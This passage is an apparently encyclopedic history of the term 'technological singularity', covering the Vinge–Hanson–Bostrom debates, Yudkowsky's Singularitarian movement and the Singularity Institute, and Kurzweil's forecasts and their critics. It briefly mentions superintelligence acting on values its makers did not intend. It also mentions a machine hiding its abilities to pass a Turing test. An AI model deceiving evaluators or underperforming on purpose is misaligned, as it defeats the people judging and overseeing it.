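In his comment, Bostrom separated three claims that people had combined under the word "singularity". "Verticality" means that technological progress becomes extremely fast. "Superintelligence" means that minds greater than human come into existence. "Unpredictability" means that people cannot know beforehand what the world will be like afterward. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, it was unclear whether Vinge had misdescribed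 the singularity or no singularity had happened.

Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he had a practical reason for leaving unpredictability out of the definition. If the world after the singularity were truly unpredictable, people would have no knowledge of it now and no way to get any. They could not work out how present choices would affect that world, so they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

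Bostrom also thought the claim was probably false. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several such agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behavior. The makers' values offered another basis for prediction, because a superintelligence could reshape the world according to whatever values it had, and Bostrom saw no reason why greater intelligence should make it reject those values. It might even want to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build such a machine.

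The argument from values depends on the makers giving the machine the values they intend. If they often fail, knowing what they want is much less useful for predicting what the machine will do. Bostrom acknowledged that they might fail, but he treated this as a serious mistake rather than the likely result. He gave the danger far more attention in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*.

Vinge replied that verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology alone would not bring about a singularity, because people would still have to solve enormously difficult design problems.

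### Could people understand posthumans?

More of the commentators attacked Vinge's word "unknowable" than any other part of his view. The physicist Michael Nielsen took it to mean "unpredictable" and pointed out that prediction does not require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving him a high probability of winning. Physics also rules some things out for any mind, such as signaling faster than light or copying an unknown quantum state. Vinge accepted that some clearly stated goals would remain out of reach. But such limits are little help in predicting how a society of superhuman minds would live, and Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could predict its politics or economy.

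Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas human language and science can describe many kinds of minds. Groups can also understand things that no member understands alone. Hanson saw a future that "just fades into a fog of possibilities", with no wall across it.

The programmer Hal Finney took a different approach on the email list, asking how well insects cope with humans. People often said that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects. A butterfly has a simple built-in model of the world in which large animals are a threat, so it avoids people, and that model predicts them well enough for its purposes. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived in human company. Finney concluded that people might predict simple aspects of posthuman behavior while understanding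 almost nothing of posthuman thought.

Finney's examples show that some predictions can succeed, but they offer limited reassurance. Insects inherited their responses from many generations that survived among large animals, while people would be meeting posthumans for the first time. The predictions that succeed may also not be the ones on which survival depends. A butterfly can flee from people, for example, but it cannot foresee that they will pave its meadow.

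Vinge told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for the strong claim, though his intuition still favored it. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He could imagine a superhuman being whose conscious, deciding part was not much deeper than a person, but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because a far more complex system worked beneath it. People might understand such a being in conversation and still be unable to match or anticipate its work.

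### Would progress run away?

Hanson also questioned the speed of the transition. He described a common picture in which an engineer repeatedly makes itself 1 percent smarter, and the task stays equally hard while the engineer gets better at it. If the first improvement takes a year, the total time in years is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + … = 101.

Infinitely many improvements then fit into 101 years, which gives a finite-time singularity. But if each improvement is also 1 percent harder than the last, the two effects cancel, so every improvement takes a year and ability grows by a steady 1 percent annually. If each is 2 percent harder, growth slows.

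Hanson gave several reasons to expect the task to become harder. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so later years of study add less. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made chip engineers far more capable for decades, yet chips improved no faster because the design work had also become harder. These are good reasons to doubt that the task would stay equally hard, but they are weaker evidence about machines that can redesign their own minds, since the human brain stayed the same in all his examples.

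Vinge replied by repeating the comparison with evolution from his 1993 essay. Finney supported him, pointing out that machines can run simulations that are faster, larger and more accurate than human thought. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which examined billions of positions. Hanson answered that economic growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years without any increase in the speed of brains. He added that computers had become vastly faster in the 20th century without a comparable acceleration of growth.

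More was a founder of the Extropians, but he wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity". He did not doubt that people would build human-level AI, but he saw no reason for superhuman AI to follow at once. He argued that human researchers already had human-level intelligence and had not found a way to raise it. Even a superintelligence, he argued, would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organizations. Businesses had used computers for decades before any clear gain in productivity.

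Vinge answered that most people he met instead found human-level AI the harder step to believe. He then described how that step might fail, and included the half-joking law about hardware and software that he later added to his essay in 2003. He still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one.

The AI theorist Alexander Chislenko doubted that computing power was the right thing to measure. Population growth had first excited futurists, then energy use, then expansion into space, and each had slowed or soon would. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Vinge accepted the general point but said computing was a special case, because it was plausibly connected to creating greater minds.

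### Hopes for transcendence

The novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a long tradition of hoping to reach a higher state. People had always tried to do so through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline, he wrote, and in the past century others had tried through knowledge and skill. His examples included Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. Such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society and a belief that salvation lay outside it.

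Brin nevertheless thought a singularity very likely, since "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, and he believed only rapid growth in wisdom could prevent disaster. This is a reason to want a singularity, but it does not make one more likely, and Brin had just warned against that kind of hope. Vinge admitted to a similar bias. He suspected he had entered the field hoping logic and technology would satisfy some inner need.

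In his comment, Broderick reported Sandberg's attempt to sort out the meanings. In the "Transcension", people become something completely different and unknowable. At the "Inflexion Point", progress reaches its greatest speed and begins to slow. The "Wall", or "Prediction Horizon", is the date after which people today can predict or understand little. Sandberg thought the Transcension the most dangerous version, because it made the singularity seem like destiny and left people feeling helpless. It also ended discussions when someone declared the world after it unknowable, much as a believer might appeal to God's will.

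Vinge chose the Wall as part of what he had meant, but added that he had never claimed anything would become infinite. Peter McCluskey, a contributor to the Extropians' FAQ, proposed renaming the idea "the transcendence" because "singularity" encouraged apocalyptic thinking. Vinge agreed that the word's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion of infinity. He liked the proposed name, although it had religious associations of its own. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he still explained that a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

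During the open debate, Vinge reduced his position to two points. He held that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He gave no date or speed. Hanson gave up at this, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That was a fair description of the new definition, but Vinge was still making forecasts. On September 15 he ranked a very hard takeoff, arising from networks of many small computers, as the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage complex software.

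The term's meanings had multiplied by then, and Yudkowsky summed up the debate in mock biblical verse. In it, the singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it", so the mathematician sees models break down and the economist sees another economic revolution.

### From believer to activist

Yudkowsky had been promoting the singularity since at least 1996. *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996) quotes Yudkowsky's instructions for one campaign. He wanted supporters to avoid the word "Extropian" where possible, because they were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". Twirlip, whose pseudonym alludes to a character in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, suggested that "singularity" was a poetic term, no more accurate than "sunrise".

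In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He assumed that superintelligent beings would know what was right better than people did. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date rather than a prediction. Vinge strongly sympathized with Yudkowsky's comment and distrusted it for that reason. He warned that many successful ideologies had described their goal as both good and inevitable, whether or not that was true.

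Yudkowsky writes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that he then asked Mark Plus for ownership of the term "Singularitarian" and received it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". Yudkowsky called "act" the key word, so his definition excluded people who merely expected a singularity, whom the older definition had included.

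Yudkowsky also required Singularitarians to treat the singularity as a natural event that people would cause with technology, and to keep any religious interpretation separate. They had to want it for everyone. Someone who hoped to become a god and leave the rest of humanity behind was not a Singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. Yudkowsky feared that mystics or would-be supermen might take over the term.

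He was less strict about the singularity itself. Someone could be a Singularitarian while defining it as a drastic change caused by faster technological progress, without any greater intelligence. He reasoned that people with quite different expectations should mostly work on the same things. But the activist sense did not displace the older one. Ray Kurzweil later used the word for his own vision in a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and other writers applied it to anyone who predicted a singularity.

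### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky allowed Singularitarians to disagree about the meaning of the term, but he tried to defend Vinge's. In a March 2000 letter to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal, reposted as *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he objected to an article that had defined the singularity by the pace of change. He wrote that Vinge had meant greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of prediction, and that others had then confused this with any graph that went to infinity, including the one for world population. His history is incomplete, since the population formula had appeared in 1960, long before Vinge's column.

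By 2007 Yudkowsky accepted that the word had several established meanings, and he sorted them in his essay "Three Major Singularity Schools". LessWrong, a discussion site he later founded, associates the accelerating change school with Kurzweil, the event horizon school with Vinge and the intelligence explosion school with Good. The accelerating change school holds that technology improves along smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can estimate when new inventions will arrive. The event horizon school holds that nobody can foresee what greater-than-human minds will do. The intelligence explosion school expects machines to improve themselves in the loop Good described.

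| Claim | Bostrom, 1998 | Sandberg, as reported by Broderick in 1998 | Yudkowsky, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes very fast | Verticality | Inflexion Point, after which it slows | Accelerating change, along a smooth curve |
| Greater minds appear | Superintelligence | Transcension, if people become those minds | Common to the event horizon and the intelligence explosion |
| Minds improve themselves in a loop | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Intelligence explosion |
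| People cannot foresee what follows | Unpredictability | Wall, or Prediction Horizon | Event horizon |

Yudkowsky argued that the moderate versions of these ideas support one another but the bold versions tend to conflict. Kurzweil's forecast is an example. He used smooth curves of improving technology to date the singularity to 2045, but he expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029. His forecast therefore assumes that the curve will hold for sixteen years in a world with minds at or above the human level. On the event horizon view, nobody today can know whether those minds will double computing power every year, double it every week or lose interest in it, which would leave the 2045 date without a basis. If the curve does hold, people can predict at least one important fact about a world with greater minds in it.

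The intelligence explosion also conflicts with the smooth curve. If machines become better at designing machines, progress should outpace a curve that human designers established. A person can avoid both conflicts by using the curve only to estimate when the first superhuman machine will appear, roughly as Vinge had done in 1993.

The event horizon view also has a weakness in its central argument, which LessWrong summarizes as the claim that one must be at least as smart as an agent to predict it. A weak chess player can predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict any of its moves. Someone who knows a mind's goal and ability can predict the outcome without knowing the method. Bostrom made a similar argument in 1998.

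In a survey he published in 2010 and revised for *The Transhumanist Reader*, Sandberg divided the term further, listing self-improving technology and a phase transition to new forms of organization alongside the meanings Yudkowsky had named. He found that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth in a mathematical model. But he noted a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, so the formal work had not settled the dispute between Hanson and Vinge.

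### The Singularity Institute and its summits

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to bring about the singularity by creating a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky was already becoming less sure that this would turn out well by itself. In the 2001 revision of his principles, he recalled once being certain that a superintelligence would also be supremely ethical. He now wrote of "Friendly AI", meaning AI deliberately designed to be benevolent. Within a few years, the institute's main purpose had become preventing harm from superhuman AI.

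According to Sandberg's survey, the institute's website defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". This definition kept Vinge's cause but left out his limit on how far people could foresee what would follow. The omission suited the institute, because people who hope to make superhuman AI safe have to believe they can know something in advance about how it will behave.

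In May 2006, the institute helped organize the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. It held the conference every year through 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. The summits brought a subject discussed on an email list to large audiences that included scientists, entrepreneurs and journalists. They also brought together people who used the term differently. Kurzweil, a leading speaker, emphasized exponential curves of technological progress, while the organizers were more interested in Good's feedback loop of machines designing better machines. Two founders of the AI company DeepMind spoke at the 2010 summit.

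Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 to teach business leaders and others about fast-moving technologies. In December 2012 it acquired the summit from the institute, which said it had agreed as part of the deal to change its own name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name that describes its research without committing it to any of the three schools.

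The institute's new name spread quickly among its supporters. *Singularitarianism*, an entry by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala last updated on January 31, 2013, connects the early activist movement with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and does not mention that it had been the Singularity Institute. Readers elsewhere still needed a reminder of the old name, and Goertzel (2015) put it in parentheses after the new one.

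## Ray Kurzweil and popular futurism

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for reading machines and speech recognition, did more than anyone else to bring the singularity to the general public. He combined Vinge's term with his own theory, the law of accelerating returns, under which technology improves exponentially because each advance helps people make the next. From this he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. Vinge had chosen the word to express a limit on how far people could foresee the future, but Kurzweil thought they could predict a good deal of what lay beyond it.

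### Vinge's word and Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil began studying technology trends in the 1970s because he had concluded that most inventions fail from bad timing, and he wanted to know what components would be available by the time a product was ready. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, ended with machines overtaking people in the first half of the 21st century, and he found it hard to look beyond that point.

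In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected the trends to continue because, he argued, each stage of biological or technological evolution supplies better tools for the next, so progress speeds up. A technology that becomes cheaper also attracts more investment, which speeds up its progress further. When one method reaches its limits, a new one takes over. His main evidence was the computing speed that $1,000 could buy, which he plotted for 49 machines. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. Over the century, engineers had moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits.

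In February 2001, J. R. Molloy posted a copy of the text to the Extropians' email list. The copy is titled "The Singularity is Near" and describes itself as the précis of a book, which came out in September 2005.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expected greater-than-human intelligence to cause much of this change but did not include it in the definition, whereas Vinge considered it the essential part.

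Kurzweil also traced his curve to a source older than Vinge's column. He opened his history of the idea with Ulam's sentence summarizing von Neumann's views, but attributed the words to von Neumann. He found "acceleration and singularity" in it and took acceleration to mean exponential growth. Ulam had written only that progress was ever accelerating, which could also describe curves that aren't exponential. In 2001 Kurzweil credited Vinge with the 1986 novel and the 1993 paper, and by 2005 he had added the Omni column.

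Kurzweil kept the limit on foresight mainly to explain the name. He wrote in the book that he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the event horizon, and he described life beyond it at length. He predicted that people would merge with their machines, live as long as they liked and spend much of their time in virtual reality. He thought the resulting civilization would still be human, whereas Vinge had expected the human era to end.

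In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that autumn, Vinge included Kurzweil's book on a reading list as an example of a soft takeoff. The label is reasonable because Kurzweil's transition takes decades. In *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), an imaginary questioner hears about human-level machines and tiny robots in the bloodstream and asks whether that is the singularity. Kurzweil answers, "No, that's just the precursor."

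### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim about the speed of progress is that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He based this on the assumption that the rate doubles every decade. The total depends on how one counts progress within each decade.

If each decade counts in full at the rate it reaches by its end, the 2000s contribute 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the 2010s contribute 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the 2090s:

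20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460.

But the rate reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If it rises smoothly, it equals 2^(t/10) after t years, and the total is

∫ 2^(t/10) dt from 0 to 100 = (10/ln 2)·(2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800.

| Rate used for each decade | Progress from 2000 to 2100, in years at the 2000 rate | Time needed for the first 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at the start of the decade | 10,230 | 34 years |
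| Rate rising smoothly | 14,800 | 30 years |
| Rate at the end of the decade | 20,460 | 25 years |

Kurzweil evidently applied each decade's closing rate to the whole decade, since he also claimed a century of progress in 25 years. Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of his talk to the Long Now Foundation, fits the same method. It gives 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, close to the 10,220 and 20,460 that closing rates produce. The method overstates the total by more than a third, but it does not affect his comparison between centuries. If the rate doubles every decade, the 21st century has 1,024 times as much progress as the 20th, whichever rates are used.

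It is much less clear what a "year of progress" is. Kurzweil measured the rate of progress by the time between major innovations, which he called paradigm shifts, but different people choose different innovations. In response, he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found a similar acceleration in all of them. Combining lists reduces the effect of one person's taste, but not of a bias the lists share. People remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones, so recent events could look closer together even if the pace had been steady.

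The historian Michael Bess makes a different objection in *Appendix L*. Kurzweil had written that people would make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. Bess argues that if the sequence continues, the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If each period were half as long as the last, the periods would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. However, Kurzweil's own rule, that the rate of progress doubles each decade, does not lead to this result. Under that rule, successive twenty-year blocks of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The periods keep shrinking, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

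### A finite curve and a chosen date

Kurzweil took the date 2045 from a curve for computing power, which rises much faster than the curve of progress. On the progress curve, 2045 is not a special point. The rate that year is about 23 times the rate in 2000, and the total progress since 2000 equals about 312 years at the 2000 rate, only 2 percent of the century's total.

He worked out the mathematics in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If better computers help people add to that knowledge in proportion to what they already have, then dW/dt = cW, and W grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the equation becomes

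dW/dt = c·e^(at)·W,

and W grows in proportion to exp((c/a)·e^(at)). This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The 2001 essay had claimed the same result, but the exponent in its formula grew only with the square of time. Both formulas give a finite value for every date.

Kurzweil, who made the word famous, also considered the hyperbolic equation dW/dt = W², which he noted does produce a true singularity. He rejected it because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential.

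Kurzweil's curve stays finite, so he needed a threshold to date the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he chose it. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. He projected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. Each year's new computers would then match the computing power of all human brains, but Kurzweil did not think this a profound enough change to count as the singularity. He set the date in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second and each year's new computers to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

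The appendix contains a formula for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, fitted to 20th-century machines:

S = 10^(6·(20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

With the same trillion dollars a year, it gives these dates for different thresholds:

| New computing power per year, as a multiple of all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2026 |
| 1,000 | 2034 |
| 1 million | 2042 |
| 1 billion | 2049 |
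| 1 trillion | 2055 |

The formula does not quite match the main text, since it reaches equality with human brains several years earlier and the billionfold mark four years later. More importantly, choosing a different threshold moves the singularity by decades, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one threshold over another. AI Impacts asks why the events of the early 2030s would not already be a profound disruption, and suggests that a billionfold could make sense as an upper limit, a date by which something disruptive should have happened.

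Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for Wired in 1995, made a more general criticism in 2006 on his website, The Technium. He wrote that the point where an exponential seems to shoot up to infinity "will always be 'just about now.'" His example was Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the time between major events against how long ago they happened, on logarithmic axes. The points form a straight line that stops some decades before the present. The political writer Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present, where the gaps between events shrink toward nothing.

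Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called this extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that the chart showed only that change had accelerated, and that one may extend a trend only on a chart with an ordinary time scale. He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is "not a discrete event", but argued that the same proportional growth can have unequal effects. When the network that became the internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million and changed the world.

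This is a good defense of thresholds in general, since a smooth curve can cross a level that matters greatly to people. But finding that level requires studying people's lives, and Kurzweil offered no comparable evidence for a billion. His concession also weakens his claim in the book that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", because the position of the knee, like that of Broderick's spike, depends on the scale of the graph.

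In the same reply, Kurzweil said the word referred to the event horizon of a black hole, not to infinity. But the book had introduced the term with a graph of 1/x rising without limit, and many readers remembered the graph. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, still derives the name from a function that goes to infinity, and identifies that function as "the rate of progress itself".

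### *The Singularity Is Nearer*

Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, kept both dates. He now said explicitly that he used the term "as a metaphor" for people's inability to comprehend such a radical change with their present intelligence. He added that they would improve their minds quickly enough to adapt. Vinge's roboticist friend had said much the same about anyone whose own intelligence kept pace with the increase.

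Kurzweil kept the date but changed what he predicted for it. In 2005, he chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence produced that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. By 2024, he had dropped that measure and instead predicted a merger, in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and extend their minds "many millions-fold". Even if everyone alive did this, the total would probably fall well short of the earlier threshold.

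Kurzweil's figures also show slower growth than he had expected. He reported that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every sixteen months, the figure he gives elsewhere in the book. In 2005 he had said that computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time was getting shorter. Doubling every year would have multiplied it about 262,000 times. At the slower pace, a billionfold increase takes 40 years instead of 30. Computing power per dollar had continued to grow exponentially, but the growth rate had not itself increased exponentially.

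Kurzweil has responded to this objection by saying that better software multiplies the gains from hardware. *Ray Kurzweil*, a commentator's collection of his statements from 2022 to 2025, reproduces these remarks. The point is fair, since AI has benefited greatly from better algorithms, but it does not fix the original calculation, which used hardware alone.

Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, conversing by text so well that judges could not tell it from a person. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil pointed out that the machine would have to hide some of its abilities, because judges would recognize a machine that solved any mathematics problem instantly. He expected AI to far surpass the best humans in most fields by then. Such a machine would already bring about the singularity as Vinge defined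 it.

Kurzweil repeated the timetable in interviews about the book. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reported that he stood by his 2029 date. In a profile published in the NZ Herald, he said humanity was only 20 years from the singularity.

### Singularity University and the press

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who had founded the XPRIZE competitions, announced Singularity University in February 2009. That summer about 40 students attended its first course, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The school, which was not an accredited university, offered courses on AI, robotics and biotechnology, and asked students to devise projects that could help a billion people within ten years.

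The school presented the singularity as something managers could prepare for. Students could find the courses useful without accepting the date of 2045 or even expecting superhuman intelligence. Diamandis expressed this attitude when he endorsed Kurzweil's 2024 book as a survival guide for people who would rather surf the "tsunami of change" than drown in it. This kind of preparation assumes that people can see what is coming, whereas Vinge had described the singularity as an opaque wall.

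The press emphasized Kurzweil's date for the singularity. In February 2011 Time's cover presented 2045 as the year man becomes immortal. A blog's copy of the article, *2045 year man becomes immortal* (2012), repeats his billionfold estimate and says that the singularity's followers "form a movement". After Kurzweil joined Google in 2012, reporters could introduce him as one of the company's senior engineers. Journalists sometimes got details wrong, as when a Fortune profile had computers surpassing people by 2027, two years before his usual date.

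There is little evidence of how widely the word spread. Smart guessed in 2001 that only a few tens of thousands of people had encountered the idea, mostly on the web. Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity in 2006 that his book was in its fourth printing and had topped Amazon's science and philosophy lists, but book sales do not show how many people encountered the word in magazines or online.

Counting the word in books or papers would not reliably show how the term spread. A search for "singularity" also finds works on mathematics and black holes, while a search for "technological singularity" misses much of Kurzweil's writing, since he usually calls it "the Singularity".

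### S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis was an awkward critic for Kurzweil, who had used his list of milestones in the book. Modis argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. Real growth tends to follow a logistic or S-shaped curve:

dx/dt = kx·(1 − x/L).

While x is far below its ceiling L, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling and then slows to a stop. Modis thought that Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" might come when a process had reached about 1 percent of its ceiling, leaving room for only another hundredfold increase. The physicist Paul Davies made the same objection in his review of the book for Nature, writing that exponential growth never lasts.

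Kurzweil had accepted part of this in 2001. He agreed that each method follows an S-curve, and predicted that the shrinking of transistors on flat chips would end by 2019. But he argued that engineers would then adopt a new method, probably three-dimensional circuits, as they had at least four times before. A chain of S-curves could therefore look like one continuing exponential. He conceded that matter and energy set a final limit, but thought it lay beyond the 21st century.

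The dispute is about whether new computing methods will keep replacing old ones. For growth to stay exponential, each new method must be ready when the old one slows and must offer at least as large a proportional gain. Computing has met these conditions for more than a century, which is good evidence that it may do so for some years more. It is weaker evidence about a further billionfold increase, and weaker still about medicine or energy, where Kurzweil expected progress to speed up as they became information technologies. The longer doubling time of sixteen months slightly favors Modis, since relative growth slows all along a logistic curve, but a single slower period cannot show how far away the curve's ceiling is.

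### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft and the founder of an institute for brain science, attacked the forecast in October 2011 in an article titled "The Singularity Isn't Near". He wrote it with the computer scientist Mark Greaves for MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To write that software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought it unlikely that researchers would understand the brain well enough by 2045.

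Their reason was what they called the complexity brake. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", because each discovery reveals more to explain and forces scientists to revise earlier ideas. They accepted that this must end some day, since the brain is finite, but until then the speed of progress would depend on powerful new theories, and nobody can predict when those will arrive. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly complained that Kurzweil confused biological data, which may grow exponentially, with insight, which grows far more slowly.

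In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book, because Allen cited only the 2001 essay. He also repeated an argument he had used against Kelly, that the brain's design is in the genome, which he had estimated at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. The brain's wiring contains vastly more detail than that, so much of it must come from simple rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly. Researchers would need to find those rules rather than every connection.

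The genome limits how much inherited information the brain's design can contain, but that limit is weaker evidence of how hard the design is to work out. A short set of instructions can have consequences that are very difficult to calculate, and the genome works only inside a living cell, which supplies much that the genome doesn't specify. A newborn brain also needs years of learning before it shows adult intelligence.

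Later events weakened both Kurzweil's argument and Allen's. Kurzweil had expected a detailed understanding of every region of the brain by about 2025, and software based on it. Neuroscientists did not get that far, but AI advanced anyway, so his forecast for 2029 has held up better than the reasons he gave for it. The language models he cites in his 2024 book, which write essays and pass bar exams, learned from huge amounts of text, and their makers neither understood nor copied a brain. This is closest to the third route on Allen's list, creating something from scratch. The complexity brake may well describe neuroscience, but it was a poor guide to the speed of AI.

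### The comparison with religion

Ken MacLeod joked about the "Rapture for nerds" seven years before Kurzweil's book appeared, and reviewers soon applied the comparison to Kurzweil. The philosopher John Gray wrote that the singularity "echoes apocalyptic myths" in which a great event interrupts history.

In his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest academic case that popular writing on AI resembles religious apocalypticism. He compared the work of Kurzweil, Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. Those texts express alienation from a corrupt world, and promise that a perfect one will soon replace it and that the faithful will enter it in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in writers who regard biology as a prison and expect people to move into machines. He wanted to explain the origins and influence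 of these hopes and did not try to test the forecasts.

Plenty in Kurzweil's writing supports a religious reading of the singularity. He calls human bodies frail "version 1.0" models, expects intelligence to spread until "the universe wakes up" and calls this the universe's destiny. He says that truly understanding the singularity changes one's view of life. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes a Unitarian education that taught him to look for the truth shared by many faiths, and says the religion he grew up with was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". One section of the book is titled "The Singularity as Transcendence".

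The resemblance to religion is limited. Kurzweil offers graphs and predicted dates that can turn out wrong, and he defines a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity rather than someone who has faith in it. He does not divide people into the saved and the damned or guarantee a happy ending. In 2024 he warned that if people fail to manage the new technologies, "our very survival is in question", though this warning is hard to reconcile with his talk of destiny.

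The comparison to prophecy does not refute Kurzweil's forecast, but it is a reason to check his assumptions for wishful thinking. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 at his predicted date of 2045. He co-wrote a health book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, and a much later singularity would probably come too late for him. The billionfold threshold deserves the most suspicion because he chose it by judgment, and a trillionfold threshold would have put the date past his hundredth birthday.

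## How AI researchers received the term

AI researchers and engineers publicly discussed the singularity in 2008 and 2009, partly because Kurzweil's book had made it popular. Most were skeptical, but many objected more to uploading, immortality or the word itself than to Good's claim that intelligent machines could design better ones. Philosophers and some computer scientists then examined that claim closely. They increasingly called the process an "intelligence explosion", and some stopped using the word "singularity".

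### The IEEE Spectrum issue of 2008

IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an international engineers' association, published a special issue on the singularity in June 2008. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette explained that most of the invited writers had neither embraced nor rejected the idea in public. Zorpette himself rejected Kurzweil's conclusion that some people alive today will live indefinitely, writing that "we all know it's wrong". He also thought that every version of the singularity centered on a conscious machine. Vinge's definition requires greater-than-human intelligence but not consciousness, although his 1993 essay did imagine computers that "wake up".

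Much of the issue therefore dealt with brains. The science writer John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Special Report The Singularity* (2008), an abridged collection of the articles, he argued that neuroscientists could not explain how a brain produces a mind or stores a memory. Their ignorance is a good reason to doubt that people will soon upload themselves, but it matters much less to Vinge's forecast, because a machine might surpass people without copying a brain.

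The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected human-level machines to arrive gradually, which would make the singularity a period rather than an event. He said such a machine would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought developing these abilities might take 10 years or 100. He also expected people to put the new technology into their own bodies, so that no purely biological humanity would remain for the machines to overthrow.

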